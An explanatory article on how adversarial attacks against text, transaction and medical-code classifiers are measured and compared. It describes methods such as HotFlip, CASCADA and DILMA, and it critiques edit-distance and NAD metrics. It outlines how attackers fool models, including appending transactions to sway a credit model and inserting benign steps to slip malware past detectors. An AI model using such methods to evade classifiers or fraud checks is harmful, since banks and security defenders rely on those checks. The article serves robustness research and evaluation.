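# How adversarial attacks on text, transaction and medical sequences are counted and compared

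## What counts as an edit to a sequence

A sequence classifier is a model that takes an ordered list of tokens and returns one label from a fixed set. A token may be a word in a film review, a coded card transaction in a bank's records, or a drug or procedure code in an insurer's files. An adversarial attack makes a few changes to the list that change the model's label but should not change the correct label. Researchers described such attacks on image classifiers in 2013 and began applying them to sequences a few years later. A paper that proposes a new attack usually reports how often it worked and how much it had to change the list. Neither measure has one agreed definition, so two papers may report different quantities under the same name.

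Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) give an early example in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network (a model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next) to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One negative review read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." When they replaced the first word with "Excellent", the network classified the review as positive. The new sentence is ungrammatical, but a person would still read it as negative.

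Card networks classify merchants by four-digit category codes. Suppose a customer's recent card purchases are 5411 (supermarket), 5541 (petrol station), 5812 (restaurant) and 5912 (pharmacy), and a model correctly guesses the customer's gender from this list. If adding one phone bill (4814) to the start of the list changes the guess, the new five-code history is an adversarial example, because the customer is still the same person.

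Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, worked with real transaction tokens that encode more than the merchant. In the token 4814_1030_3, for example, 4814 is the merchant code, 1030 is the transaction type and 3 is the band the amount falls into, from 0 (the smallest tenth) to 9. They also note that edits to transactions are limited in a way that edits to text are not, because someone who wants a better credit score can add a transaction to the history the bank holds but cannot remove one.

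### Why gradients do not carry over

An attacker who holds the parameters of an image classifier can compute the gradient of the model's cost, its error on the correct label, with respect to every pixel. The gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel so that the error grows. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇c)

Here x is the image, c is the cost function and ε is a small step size. A pixel can always be slightly brighter or darker, so x* is still an image.

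A word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. The model converts each word into a list of coordinates, called its embedding, and its output has a gradient with respect to those coordinates. But only a finite number of points in that space correspond to words. Papernot and colleagues used a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with 128 coordinates, and almost every point that a gradient step can reach matches none of them.

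A two-dimensional example shows the problem with taking gradient steps on word embeddings. Suppose "dull" is at (1, 1), its nearest neighbour, "slow", is at (1.8, 1), and the gradient is positive in both coordinates. A step of 0.1 in each coordinate leads to (1.1, 1.1), where there is no word. Rounding to the closest word gives "dull" again, so the text doesn't change, and the same happens with every step shorter than 0.4. A step of 0.5 leads to (1.5, 1.5), which rounds to "slow", but "slow" differs from "dull" only in the first coordinate, while the gradient step was in both. The gradient also described the slope at "dull", and there is little reason to trust it so far away.

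Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) used the step-and-round recipe as a baseline in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*. The baseline picks a random token, shifts its embedding by the fast gradient sign method, and swaps in the token whose embedding is closest. On a set of bank transactions labelled by customer age, it made 0.33 edits per sequence on average. Edits come in whole numbers, so at least two thirds of those sequences were unchanged. The paper gives no reason for the low figure, but rounding back to the starting token would produce it.

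Papernot and colleagues worked around the problem by using only the sign of the gradient in each coordinate. For a chosen word, their algorithm searches the dictionary for the replacement whose difference from the original best matches the wanted signs. It replaces words one at a time until the prediction changes. The network misclassified all 2,000 reviews after an average of 9.18 word changes per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

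The attack loop has no limit on edits and stops only when the label changes, so the 100% success rate is less informative than the average of 9.18 edits. The authors attacked only reviews on which they had trained the network. It classified all of these correctly before the attack, compared with 78.21% of unseen reviews, for which the paper reports no attack results. The authors also raise difficulties that later work takes up. They identify the finite set of valid inputs as the obstacle, leave the grammar of the altered reviews to future work, and suggest measuring the size of a change by the number of changed steps.

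### Two ways to count

Counting changed steps is simple when the attacker only replaces tokens, but the count can be badly wrong when tokens are inserted or deleted. The Levenshtein distance is usually used instead. It is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other.

One can compute it without trying every possible chain of edits. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the original and the first j tokens of the edited sequence. Getting from i tokens to none takes i deletions, and getting from none to j tokens takes j insertions:

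D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

Every other value follows from three values already known:

D(i, j) = min { 1 + D(i, j−1), r + D(i−1, j−1), 1 + D(i−1, j) }

with r = 0 if token i of the original equals token j of the edited sequence, and r = 1 if it does not. The first option inserts a token, the second keeps or replaces one, and the third deletes one. For the card history above, with the original down the side and the edited history along the top, the recurrence fills this table:

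| | none | 4814 | 5411 | 5541 | 5812 | 5912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5411 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5541 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5812 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5912 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the cell where row 5411 meets column 5411, the total would be 2 + 1 edits coming from above, 1 + 1 from the left, and 1 + 0 from the diagonal, because the codes match. The cell takes the smallest total, which is 1. The remaining codes also match, so the total stays at 1 down the diagonal to the bottom right corner, which gives the distance between the two sequences as one edit.

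Comparing the same two histories position by position gives five mismatches for one added phone bill. The first position changes from 5411 to 4814, the second from 5541 to 5411, and so on. All four original positions differ, and the fifth has no counterpart in the original history. An attacker who can only add transactions will run into this problem constantly.

Even for sequences of equal length, the number of positions that differ can be much larger than the Levenshtein distance, though it is never smaller. "Flaw" and "lawn" differ in all four positions, but their Levenshtein distance is only two, because deleting the f and adding an n at the end turns "flaw" into "lawn".

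The Levenshtein distance counts a replacement as 1, but a variant counts it as 2 because it amounts to a deletion plus an insertion. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* (2025 draft), "intention" and "execution" are 5 apart by the first count and 8 apart by the second. Papers on attacks mostly count a replacement as 1. Fursov and colleagues, in their paper on differentiable language model attacks, state explicitly that any insertion, deletion or replacement counts as 1.

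They name the result the word error rate, or WER, and this invites confusion. The term comes from speech recognition, where it is a true rate: the edits between a transcript and the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. In much of the literature on attacks, WER is the bare count. The division comes back under the name normalised WER, and in the paper with the merchant codes Fursov and colleagues divide by the length of the longer sequence:

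normalised WER = WER / max(length before, length after)

The normalised count lies between 0 and 1. For the phone bill it is 1/5, or 0.20; the speech convention would give 1/4. Raw and normalised counts can rank the same results in opposite orders. DILMA, the attack that Fursov and colleagues build from a language model, averaged 2.10 edits on news headlines and 2.62 on film reviews. The headlines average 6.61 words and the reviews 18.44, so dividing the averages gives roughly 0.32 edits per word for the headlines and 0.14 for the reviews.

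Attacks that only replace words usually come with a third measure, the share of words changed, often called the perturbation rate. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still defines it by position, as the number of places where the old and new words differ divided by the length of the sentence. This works for their attack because it keeps the length fixed. For an attack that inserts tokens, the same formula would count one added phone bill as a change to 100% of the history.

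### One set of attacks, several scores

Five invented attacks show how much the summary figures can differ. Attack A is the film review containing "Excellent", and attack B is the phone bill. The column "Share by position" is the number of mismatched positions, including the unmatched fifth position in B, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

| Attack | Tokens before | Edits | Raw WER | Normalised WER | Share by position | Right before attack | Label changed |
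|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 replacement | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| B | 4 | 1 insertion | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| C | 8 | 4 replacements | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| D | 5 | 1 replacement | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| E | 10 | 2 replacements | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no | no |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes. Most researchers attack only the inputs that the model first gets right, reasoning that a wrong answer needs no attack. Of the five inputs A to E, this leaves A to D, and the attack changes three of those four predictions, so the success rate is 75%. Dividing by all five inputs instead gives 60%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 80%, but this mistakenly includes E, which the model got wrong before the attack.

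After-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attack is over. Only D qualifies, so it is 1/5, or 20%. If the success rate covers only the inputs that were right at first, the two measures are linked:

after-attack accuracy = accuracy before × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, 80% × 25% = 20%. So a low after-attack accuracy can result from a strong attack or from a model that was already inaccurate before the attack.

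The average size of a change also depends on whether it is taken over the successful attacks or all inputs. The mean raw WER is 2.0 and the mean normalised WER is 0.27 over the three successes, compared with 1.8 and 0.24 over all five inputs. The mean share by position over the three successes is 0.53, about twice the normalised WER, and the phone bill accounts for all of that difference.

TextAttack is an open-source library for running attacks on language models. Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a run of DeepWordBug, which makes small changes to the spelling of words, against a recurrent network trained on film reviews. The network misclassified 43 of 200 reviews before the attack. TextAttack attacked the other 157 and failed on 29, so the success rate was 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. Dividing the same 128 successes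 by all 200 reviews would give 64%. If the network had started at 95% accuracy and the attack had succeeded at the same rate, the after-attack accuracy would have been about 17.5%.

On average, the same run changed 15.5% of the words and took 32.7 queries (requests to the model for an output). TextAttack attributes these averages to "157 successful attacks", although it reports elsewhere that 128 succeeded. This is probably a writing error, but it is unclear whether the averages include the 29 failures.

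Many evaluations also set an edit budget, the largest number or share of edits an attack may make. The choice of distance then affects the success rate. If the five attacks are capped at 20%, A and B stay within the cap by normalised WER and C does not, so the success rate is 2/4. Measured by position, B also exceeds the cap, and the rate falls to 1/4.

### Characters, words and pieces of words

DeepWordBug alters characters, but the 15.5% figure is a share of words. The choice of unit is another convention, and it affects the numbers more than one might expect.

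Misspelling "dollar" as "dolar" in the film review deletes one of the sentence's 52 characters (counting spaces but not the full stop), a change of about 2%. Counted in words, it is one replacement in ten, or 10%. Modern language models mostly use subwords instead, which are frequent strings that may be whole words or fragments, and a rare spelling tends to be split into more pieces than the common one. If each of the ten original words is a single piece and "dolar" becomes "d", "ol" and "ar", the misspelling counts as three edits (one replacement and two insertions) in a sequence that is now twelve pieces long, or 25%.

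Transactions have a similar problem. If an attacker raises the amount in 4814_1030_3 by one band, the token becomes 4814_1030_4, which counts as one edit. Changing the merchant, type and amount together also counts as one edit, because the token is the smallest unit counted. Edit counts also don't measure validity, which is whether the edited sequence still deserves its old label.

### What the attacker can see

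An attacker who sees more of the target model, the classifier under attack, can find smaller changes with less effort, so edit counts are hard to compare across levels of access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, as Papernot and colleagues did. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this access and relies on the model's responses to queries, which may include its confidence in each label or, in the hard-label setting, only the predicted label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) consider the hard-label setting the practical one because, they write in *LBA*, most commercial services return no confidence scores.

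An attacker who can see confidence scores can blank out one word, watch the score for "negative" fall from, say, 0.97 to 0.80, and conclude that the word is worth replacing. If the attacker sees only labels, nearly every such test returns "negative" again, so hard-label attacks have to infer statistically which words to change. Liang and colleagues hold a few words fixed, disturb the others at random, and record how often the label stays the same. If it nearly always does, the fixed words are the ones to attack. Guo and colleagues keep a tally of the positions where changes have flipped the label so far.

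All of this takes queries, which cost money and attract attention, so both papers set a query budget that limits how many queries the attacker may make. The budget also affects the edit count. Many hard-label attacks first make random replacements until the label changes, then work back towards the original text, so the sooner the queries run out, the more edits remain.

Some attackers barely query the target model. They train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the altered sequence also fools the target. Papernot and colleagues knew of this method from work on other neural networks and left its use against recurrent networks to later research. DILMA uses it on sequences. The target model was a recurrent network, and the substitute was a different type of network trained on half of the data. On transactions labelled by gender, the substitute was 67% accurate and the target was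 68% accurate.

The word "black-box" therefore covers both an attacker who reads a confidence score after every trial and one who never queries the target model during the search. In slides on a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev classifies query access as part of an attacker's capabilities and the grades of "box" as part of an attacker's knowledge, a distinction few attack papers make as carefully.

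### Which attack is stronger?

Two attacks can be hard to compare even when they are measured with the same distance, unit and data, because one may change much more of each sequence than the other. In the paper with the merchant codes, Fursov and colleagues attacked a gender classifier with several methods. HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate which replacement will most harm the model's predictions, lowered its accuracy by 0.26 at a normalised WER of 0.10. A random walk through the embedding space, steered towards misclassified sequences close to the original, lowered it by 0.55 at a normalised WER of 0.72. The histories average 10.25 transactions, so HotFlip changed about one transaction in each and the walk about seven.

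The authors had tuned the methods to make roughly equal numbers of edits, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but the edit rates still differed by a factor of seven. If one attack had done more damage with fewer edits, it would clearly be the stronger. Here the walk did about twice the damage but rewrote most of the history to do it. Ranking attacks that differ in both success and edit count requires a measure that weighs one against the other, and Fursov and colleagues proposed the normalised accuracy drop.

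## The normalised accuracy drop and its two formulas

The normalised accuracy drop (NAD) credits an attack for each input whose predicted label it changes, and gives less credit the more edits the change took. Fursov and colleagues published two formulas for it in 2020, one in the paper with the merchant codes and the other in the DILMA paper. The formulas differ in how fast the credit shrinks as edits increase and in which inputs they count, so switching from one to the other can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

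HotFlip tries single-token replacements, so it directly controls how many tokens it changes. CASCADA, the main attack of the merchant-code paper, searches an embedding of the whole sequence, and DILMA samples from a language model. Both produce a whole new sequence and need an extra mechanism to keep it close to the original. A score that counts edits was therefore likely to favour HotFlip.

### HotFlip

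*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a white-box attack that changes single characters in news articles. The same method works for words and transaction codes, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives the formula for words.

To the model, each token is a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every token in the dictionary, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b at position i moves the 1 from entry a to entry b. The model's cost J has a slope with respect to every entry, including the entries that are 0. The slopes give an estimate of what the replacement would do:

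estimated rise in J = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

Suppose the review is "dull film" and the dictionary's four words have these slopes at the first position: 0.2 for "dull", 0.3 for "slow", 0.1 for "film" and 1.4 for "witty". Replacing "dull" with "slow" should then raise the cost by 0.1, and replacing it with "witty" by 1.2. If no replacement at the second position has a higher estimate, HotFlip changes the review to "witty film".

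One forward run of the model and one backward run, which computes the gradient, give the slopes for all positions and tokens. Testing every replacement exactly would take about 100,000 runs for a ten-word review and a dictionary of 10,000 words. To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the few most promising sequences, adds an edit to each, and repeats.

HotFlip has no rounding problem because its candidates are all real tokens. But it uses the slope at the old token to predict the effect of a full replacement. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that this estimate may be wrong and describes a slower variant, HotFlip+, which checks promising candidates by running the model on them. A straight-line estimate also grows with the distance between two embeddings, so it tends to favour distant tokens, where it is least reliable. That may be why HotFlip relied on a few strong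 words when Fursov and colleagues ran it on news headlines. It turned "determined jones jumps into finals" into "arafat jones jumps into finals" and replaced the end of "tiny memory card for mobiles launched" with "economy economy".

Ebrahimi and colleagues had expected this kind of trouble with words, so they allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules they could build only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. "Launched" and "economy" are different parts of speech, so Fursov and colleagues evidently ran HotFlip without these rules, and their figures for it come from a much less restricted attack.

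### Moving the whole sequence

CASCADA uses a recurrent encoder to turn the sequence x into an embedding z, and a recurrent decoder to turn z back into a sequence. Fursov and colleagues trained the pair to restore sequences in which they had deleted, inserted, swapped or replaced tokens. They hoped that points near z would decode into plausible sequences similar to x, so that an attacker could move z slightly and decode the result.

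The simplest version adds random noise to z, starting again from the original point each time. The MCMC walk (for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods) continues from the last point it accepted. It decodes each new point, counts the edits w, looks at the label, and accepts the point with probability

α = exp(−w/σ_wer − s/σ_class)

where s is 1 if the label is unchanged and 0 if it has changed. The two σ values set how heavily edits and failures count against a candidate. With σ_wer = 5 and σ_class = 1, the walk accepts a candidate two edits away with probability 0.67 if the label has changed and 0.25 if it hasn't.

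CASCADA itself replaces the random steps with gradient descent. It searches for the z that minimises

C_s(z) + λ · WER_deep(z, z₀)

Here z₀ is the starting embedding, C_s is a substitute model's score for the label under attack, WER_deep is an estimate of the normalised WER, and λ sets how heavily edits are penalised. The same procedure then selects from 100 candidates for every method in the comparison, including HotFlip. It takes the candidate that changes the label with the fewest edits or, if none changes the label, the one with the lowest score for the original label.

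### An edit distance with a gradient

CASCADA needs a learned distance because the true one has no useful gradient. The Levenshtein recurrence works on whole tokens and whole-number counts, and a small change in z usually leaves the decoded sequence unchanged. Fursov and colleagues trained a network to predict the normalised WER of two sequences from their embeddings. For each dataset they generated about two million pairs, mostly a sequence and a slightly altered copy. They also included some pairs of unrelated sequences so that the training data covered large distances.

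The network's predictions were off by 0.15 on average, or 1.5 edits in a sequence of ten. That is more than the 0.10 by which HotFlip changed the average gender history. A distance with that error can keep a search from rewriting everything, but it can hardly distinguish one edit from two unless it is much more accurate for near-identical pairs than for the rest. The final selection limits the effect of this error because it uses the exact WER of the decoded candidates.

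The published formula also has a sign error. It sets WER_deep to ½(cos + 1), where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors that the network computes. For identical sequences cos is 1, so the formula gives a distance of 1 instead of 0. Minimising this expression would push the new sequence away from the old one. CASCADA's edit rates are lower than those of the random methods, so the code probably has the sign right.

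### SamplingFool and DILMA

DILMA uses a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden tokens from the tokens around them. For each position in a sequence, the model gives a probability for every token in the dictionary. SamplingFool, a baseline in the DILMA paper, draws a token at each position from these probabilities. A temperature setting controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. SamplingFool never adjusts the language model to fool a classifier, so it is effectively a random search among plausible sequences.

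DILMA does adjust the language model, separately for each input, so that its samples become more likely to change the label. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, a later version of the work that deals only with text, write the loss as

loss = β · (1 − DL)² − log(1 − C_y)

C_y is the probability that the substitute model gives to the correct label, DL is a learned estimate of the raw WER, and β is a weight. If C_y falls from 0.97 to 0.10, the second term falls from 3.5 to 0.1. The first term is zero when DL is 1, so it penalises a one-edit change less than an unchanged sequence or a two-edit change.

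In each round, DILMA passes the sequence through the language model, samples a new sequence, computes the loss, and uses the gradient to update the last layers of the language model. It then samples from the updated model to collect candidates. It picks the candidate with the lowest exact WER among those that fool the substitute model.

A random draw of a token has no gradient, so the update step needs a workaround. The Gumbel-Softmax method draws a random number g_j from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) for each token j, adds it to log p_j, and takes the token with the largest sum. This selects token j with probability p_j, just as an ordinary draw would, but the randomness now comes from numbers that do not depend on the model. Replacing "take the largest" with a softmax gives each token a weight that varies smoothly with the probabilities:

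y_j = exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ)

Suppose the language model gives "slow" a probability of 0.7 and "witty" 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.3. Adding each random number to the natural log of its word's probability gives −0.26 for "slow" and 0.10 for "witty", so "witty" is chosen. Its weight is 0.59 at a temperature τ of 1 and 0.97 at a temperature of 0.1. DILMA puts the actual word "witty" into the sequence but computes the gradient as if it had used the weights.

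The gradient therefore describes a blend of tokens that no classifier will receive. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) addressed this problem in a later attack that also searches a continuous space of token probabilities. The attack converts the solution back to real tokens in several steps and compensates for the error as it does so.

### How much is a second edit worth?

In the CASCADA paper, NAD is

NAD = (1/|Z|) · Σ [label changed] · (L − WER)/(L − 1)

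The sum runs over Z, the set of inputs that the target model first classified correctly. The bracket is 1 if the attack changed the label and 0 otherwise, and L is the length of the sequence before or after the attack, whichever is longer. In the DILMA paper the formula is

NAD = (1/N) · Σ [label changed] · 1/WER

and the sum runs over all N inputs, right or wrong. In both formulas WER is the raw count, and a change of label after one edit earns full credit. The credit for further edits differs:

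| Edits | 1/WER form | Length form, L = 10 | Length form, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | |

Suppose attack A changes the label of 50% of inputs with one edit each, and attack B changes 90% with two edits each. Assume the model classified every input correctly, so the question of which inputs count doesn't arise. By the 1/WER form, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45, so A ranks higher. By the length form, A still scores 0.50, but B scores 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 on sequences of ten tokens and 0.90 × 1/2 = 0.45 on sequences of three. With these success rates, B ranks higher by the length form whenever the sequences have four or more tokens.

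Rewriting the formulas in terms of edit budgets shows where the disagreement comes from. Let S(k) be the share of inputs whose label the attack changed with at most k edits. Then the 1/WER form is

NAD = S(1)/2 + S(2)/6 + S(3)/12 + S(4)/20 + …

with S(k) divided by k(k + 1). Half of the total weight is on what the attack achieves with a single edit. If all sequences have the same length L, the length form is the plain average of S(1), S(2) and so on up to S(L − 1), so success within nine edits counts as much as success within one. An attack that has to append k tokens can never score more than 1/k by the 1/WER form, however often it succeeds.

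Neither weighting is based on the attacker or the data. Someone who knows that a fraudster can add at most three transactions would want S(3), but both formulas combine it with values for irrelevant budgets.

### A complete reversal

The comparison on gender transactions in the CASCADA paper, part of which came up earlier, has four attacks. Sorting them by accuracy drop gives exactly the opposite order to sorting them by NAD:

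| Attack | Accuracy drop | Normalised WER | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC walk | 0.55 | 0.719 | 0.333 |
| Random walk | 0.40 | 0.561 | 0.334 |
| CASCADA | 0.32 | 0.198 | 0.426 |
| HotFlip | 0.26 | 0.100 | 0.623 |

The edit rates differ so much that the choice of score determines which attack ranks first. The authors conclude that the embedding-based attacks are better and that NAD places "too significant emphasis on WER values". Yet the formula they criticise puts less weight on WER than the 1/WER form does. Under 1/WER, the MCMC walk, which made about seven edits per history, would score roughly 0.14 even if every label had changed.

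Their other argument against HotFlip is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sequence is under a language model. The logarithm of the perplexity was 5.15 for HotFlip's transaction histories and between 4.28 and 4.49 for the others, so HotFlip's histories were less typical of real ones. NAD does not account for perplexity. But a typical sequence may not keep its label. CASCADA turned the headline "tunisian president ben ali reelected" into "bayern hat toshiba got reelected", and a reader would no longer be sure that it belongs under world news.

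Across all the headlines, HotFlip lowered accuracy by 0.67 at a normalised WER of 0.218, while CASCADA lowered it by 0.62 at 0.385. HotFlip lowered accuracy more with fewer edits, as it also did on the insurance-fraud data, so NAD is not needed to rank the two attacks on either dataset.

### A score larger than the accuracy drop

HotFlip's NAD on the gender transactions is 0.623, although accuracy fell by only 0.26. The normalisation can't explain why NAD is higher, because it can only reduce the credit for a changed label. The paper does not comment on the difference, but it probably arises because NAD counts a changed label even when the change corrects a wrong answer, as it always does when there are only two labels.

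Suppose the model starts with 700 of 1,000 customers right, and a one-edit attack changes 65% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. The model loses 455 correct answers and gains 195, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 44%, a drop of 0.26. NAD is 0.65 over the 700 customers it first got right. Both numbers are close to the published ones. The 70% is an assumption, since the paper gives no starting accuracy. But if no wrong answers had become right, the model's starting accuracy could have been at most 42% (0.26/0.623), which is worse than guessing.

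The DILMA paper's formula goes further and counts those corrections as successes for the attack. In one of the paper's experiments, HotFlip attacked a model that predicts customers' age group, which Fursov and colleagues had retrained to resist HotFlip. The attack had an NAD of 0.68, even though the model did better under attack, with its probability for the correct age group rising by 0.17 on average.

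### Attacking again after retraining

The strongest argument for DILMA, regardless of which attack makes the fewest edits, is that it still works after adversarial training. In this defence, a bank that discovers an attack adds attacked sequences with their correct labels to its training data and retrains the model. Fursov and colleagues ran each attack before and after such retraining. On the gender transactions, HotFlip was the better attack before retraining, but its NAD then fell from 0.97 to 0.10, which made it nearly useless. The NAD of DILMA with sampling, which draws many candidates and keeps the best, only fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

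They report that average edit counts were the same before and after retraining, so the collapse must come from fewer changed labels. If HotFlip had relied on a few strong transaction codes, as it did on a few strong words in the headlines, the retrained model would only have had to learn to ignore those codes. DILMA's sequences vary more, so ignoring a few codes would not be enough.

A less favourable explanation also fits DILMA's stable score. The target model predicts gender correctly for 68% of customers, so the evidence in any one history is weak. A language model that resamples a few transactions may produce a history more typical of the other gender, and a good model should then change its answer, even after retraining. A reader can check whether an altered film review still fits its label, but nobody can do this for gender by looking at ten card transactions.

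Ebrahimi and colleagues had already run this test on their news classifier, retraining it on HotFlip's character changes and then attacking it again. The attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, a much smaller effect than on the transactions. They used a faster, cruder version of the attack for training than for testing, and suggest this is the main reason so many attacks still worked.

The 2021 version repeats the experiment on texts, with RoBERTa, a large pre-trained language model, as the target and a small recurrent network as the substitute. Each cell shows NAD, calculated with the 1/WER formula, before and after retraining on 5,000 examples. The PWWS attack replaces words with dictionary synonyms, and "DILMA with DL" includes the learned distance in its loss.

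| Attack | News headlines | Dialogue requests | Film phrases (SST-2) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.017 / 0.012 | 0.156 / 0.034 | 0.120 / 0.077 | 0.071 / 0.054 |
| HotFlip | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.090 / 0.084 | 0.023 / 0.001 | 0.034 / 0.011 |
| PWWS | 0.018 / 0.011 | 0.142 / 0.025 | 0.156 / 0.068 | 0.102 / 0.072 |
| DILMA with DL | 0.022 / 0.004 | 0.241 / 0.131 | 0.208 / 0.172 | 0.052 / 0.020 |

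Fursov and colleagues describe DILMA as resistant to adversarial training, which holds for the film phrases and partly for the dialogue requests. On the headlines, DILMA lost more than four fifths of its score after adversarial training and finished below the three competitors in the table. On the film reviews, PWWS scored higher than DILMA both before and after the training. None of these results is close to the 0.83 and 0.82 on transactions.

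The scores on headlines also don't show how much DILMA rewrote. Plain DILMA, without the learned distance, had the best score before retraining, 0.023, and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 95% to 82%. At least 13% of the labels must have changed, so each change scored at most about 0.18 on average (0.023/0.13). That corresponds to between five and six edits in headlines that average 6.61 words.

### Training a detector

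Another defence keeps the classifier unchanged and puts a detector in front of it. Fursov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to tell original from attacked sequences and reported its ROC AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked sequence a higher suspicion score than a random original. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 2020 paper they claim that detectors do only slightly better than chance against their attacks, but they report values of 0.97 to 0.98 for the medical records.

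In the 2021 version, HotFlip was the hardest attack to detect on three of the four datasets, with values between 0.43 and 0.46. DILMA with DL scored 0.73 on the headlines, 0.65 on the film phrases, 0.52 on the film reviews, and 0.43 on the dialogue requests, the one dataset where it was harder to detect than HotFlip. The authors attribute HotFlip's results to its "smaller and more careful changes". But HotFlip had lowered accuracy on the headlines only from 95% to 94%. An attack that left every sequence unchanged would also be undetectable, so a detector's score means little without the attack's success rate.

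The result also depends on the detector. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) presents a detector that measures how much a text's embedding shifts when important words are masked. It reached over 85% accuracy across three types of attack and two target models, and it worked on unseen attacks without retraining. A network trained for one attack on one dataset is a weaker test than this detector.

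### Averages below one edit, and tuning on the score

The 1/WER form requires every attacked sequence to differ from the original by at least one edit, which the 2021 version states as an assumption. But an appendix to the DILMA paper lists average WERs below 1, including 0.33 for the step-and-round baseline on age transactions, so some sequences were unchanged. For these, the formula gives 0/0. The code presumably counts them as failed attacks. If so, NAD can't exceed the average WER, because only changed sequences add to NAD, and each adds at most 1 while having a WER of at least 1.

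A more serious problem is that both versions of the work chose DILMA's settings by searching for the best NAD and then compared attacks by NAD. If the competing attacks ran at their default settings, some of DILMA's lead comes from this tuning. DILMA's loss is also smallest at exactly one edit, where the 1/WER form of NAD gives full credit, an advantage that HotFlip and PWWS did not have. Tuning each attack on separate data with equal effort, or comparing them on a measure that none was tuned for, would have shown how much this matters.

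### Crowd workers on the text-only version

No version of NAD measures validity, so Fursov and colleagues also ran a human evaluation. They altered 200 SST-2 sentences with five attacks and had five crowd workers label each result as positive or negative. For every attack, the majority vote matched the original label about 70% of the time, give or take two points. The figure was 72% for HotFlip and 70% for DILMA.

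The authors take this as a sign that DILMA's sentences are adequate, but they give no agreement figure for the unaltered sentences. If workers agree with the original labels on 95% of those, the attacks spoiled about a quarter of the sentences. If they agree on only 72%, the attacks spoiled almost none. The second case is plausible because HotFlip's output and the original film phrases scored the same, to two decimals, on a measure of how varied their word pairs were. HotFlip may therefore have left most of the phrases unchanged, in which case its 72% agreement would be close to the figure for unaltered sentences.

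Some of the published examples suggest the opposite. DILMA changed "flat, misguided comedy" to "witty and misguide good comedy", which most readers would call praise. Ebrahimi and colleagues had avoided the ambiguity in their test of character changes by reporting that workers labelled 87.49% of clean news articles correctly and 85.71% of attacked ones.

### One score or two?

A combined score is useful because software that searches for the best settings needs a single number to maximise, and accuracy drop alone would steer it towards attacks that rewrite everything. NAD also links each success to the number of edits it took, which separate averages do not. For example, one attack might change half of the labels with one edit each and fail on the other inputs after five edits each. Another might need five edits for each success and give up after one edit on the other half. Both have a success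 rate of 50% and a mean WER of 3, but the 1/WER form gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.10. Averaging edits over the successes alone would also separate them.

A combined score can also reveal a drawback that the researchers using it overlook. When Fursov and colleagues restricted CASCADA on the headlines to only adding, only replacing or only swapping tokens, the accuracy drop stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and they called the performance comparable. But the restricted attacks needed about a third more edits, and NAD fell from 0.492 to between 0.333 and 0.382.

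The main argument against NAD is that an edit matters more in some domains than in others. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) describes an attack on malware detectors that inserts fragments of harmless behaviour between the steps of a malicious program. The program still works after the insertions, so twenty of them harm validity no more than one does, but for the same accuracy drop the 1/WER form would give the attack with twenty insertions a twentieth of the score. The paper simply reports how far detection rates fall.

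The CASCADA paper also shows the trade-off in a better way, by plotting the accuracy drop against the WER for 599 runs of the attack, each with different settings. With such a plot for every attack, a reader can pick an edit rate and see which attack lowers accuracy most at that rate, without having to accept a formula's penalty for a second edit.

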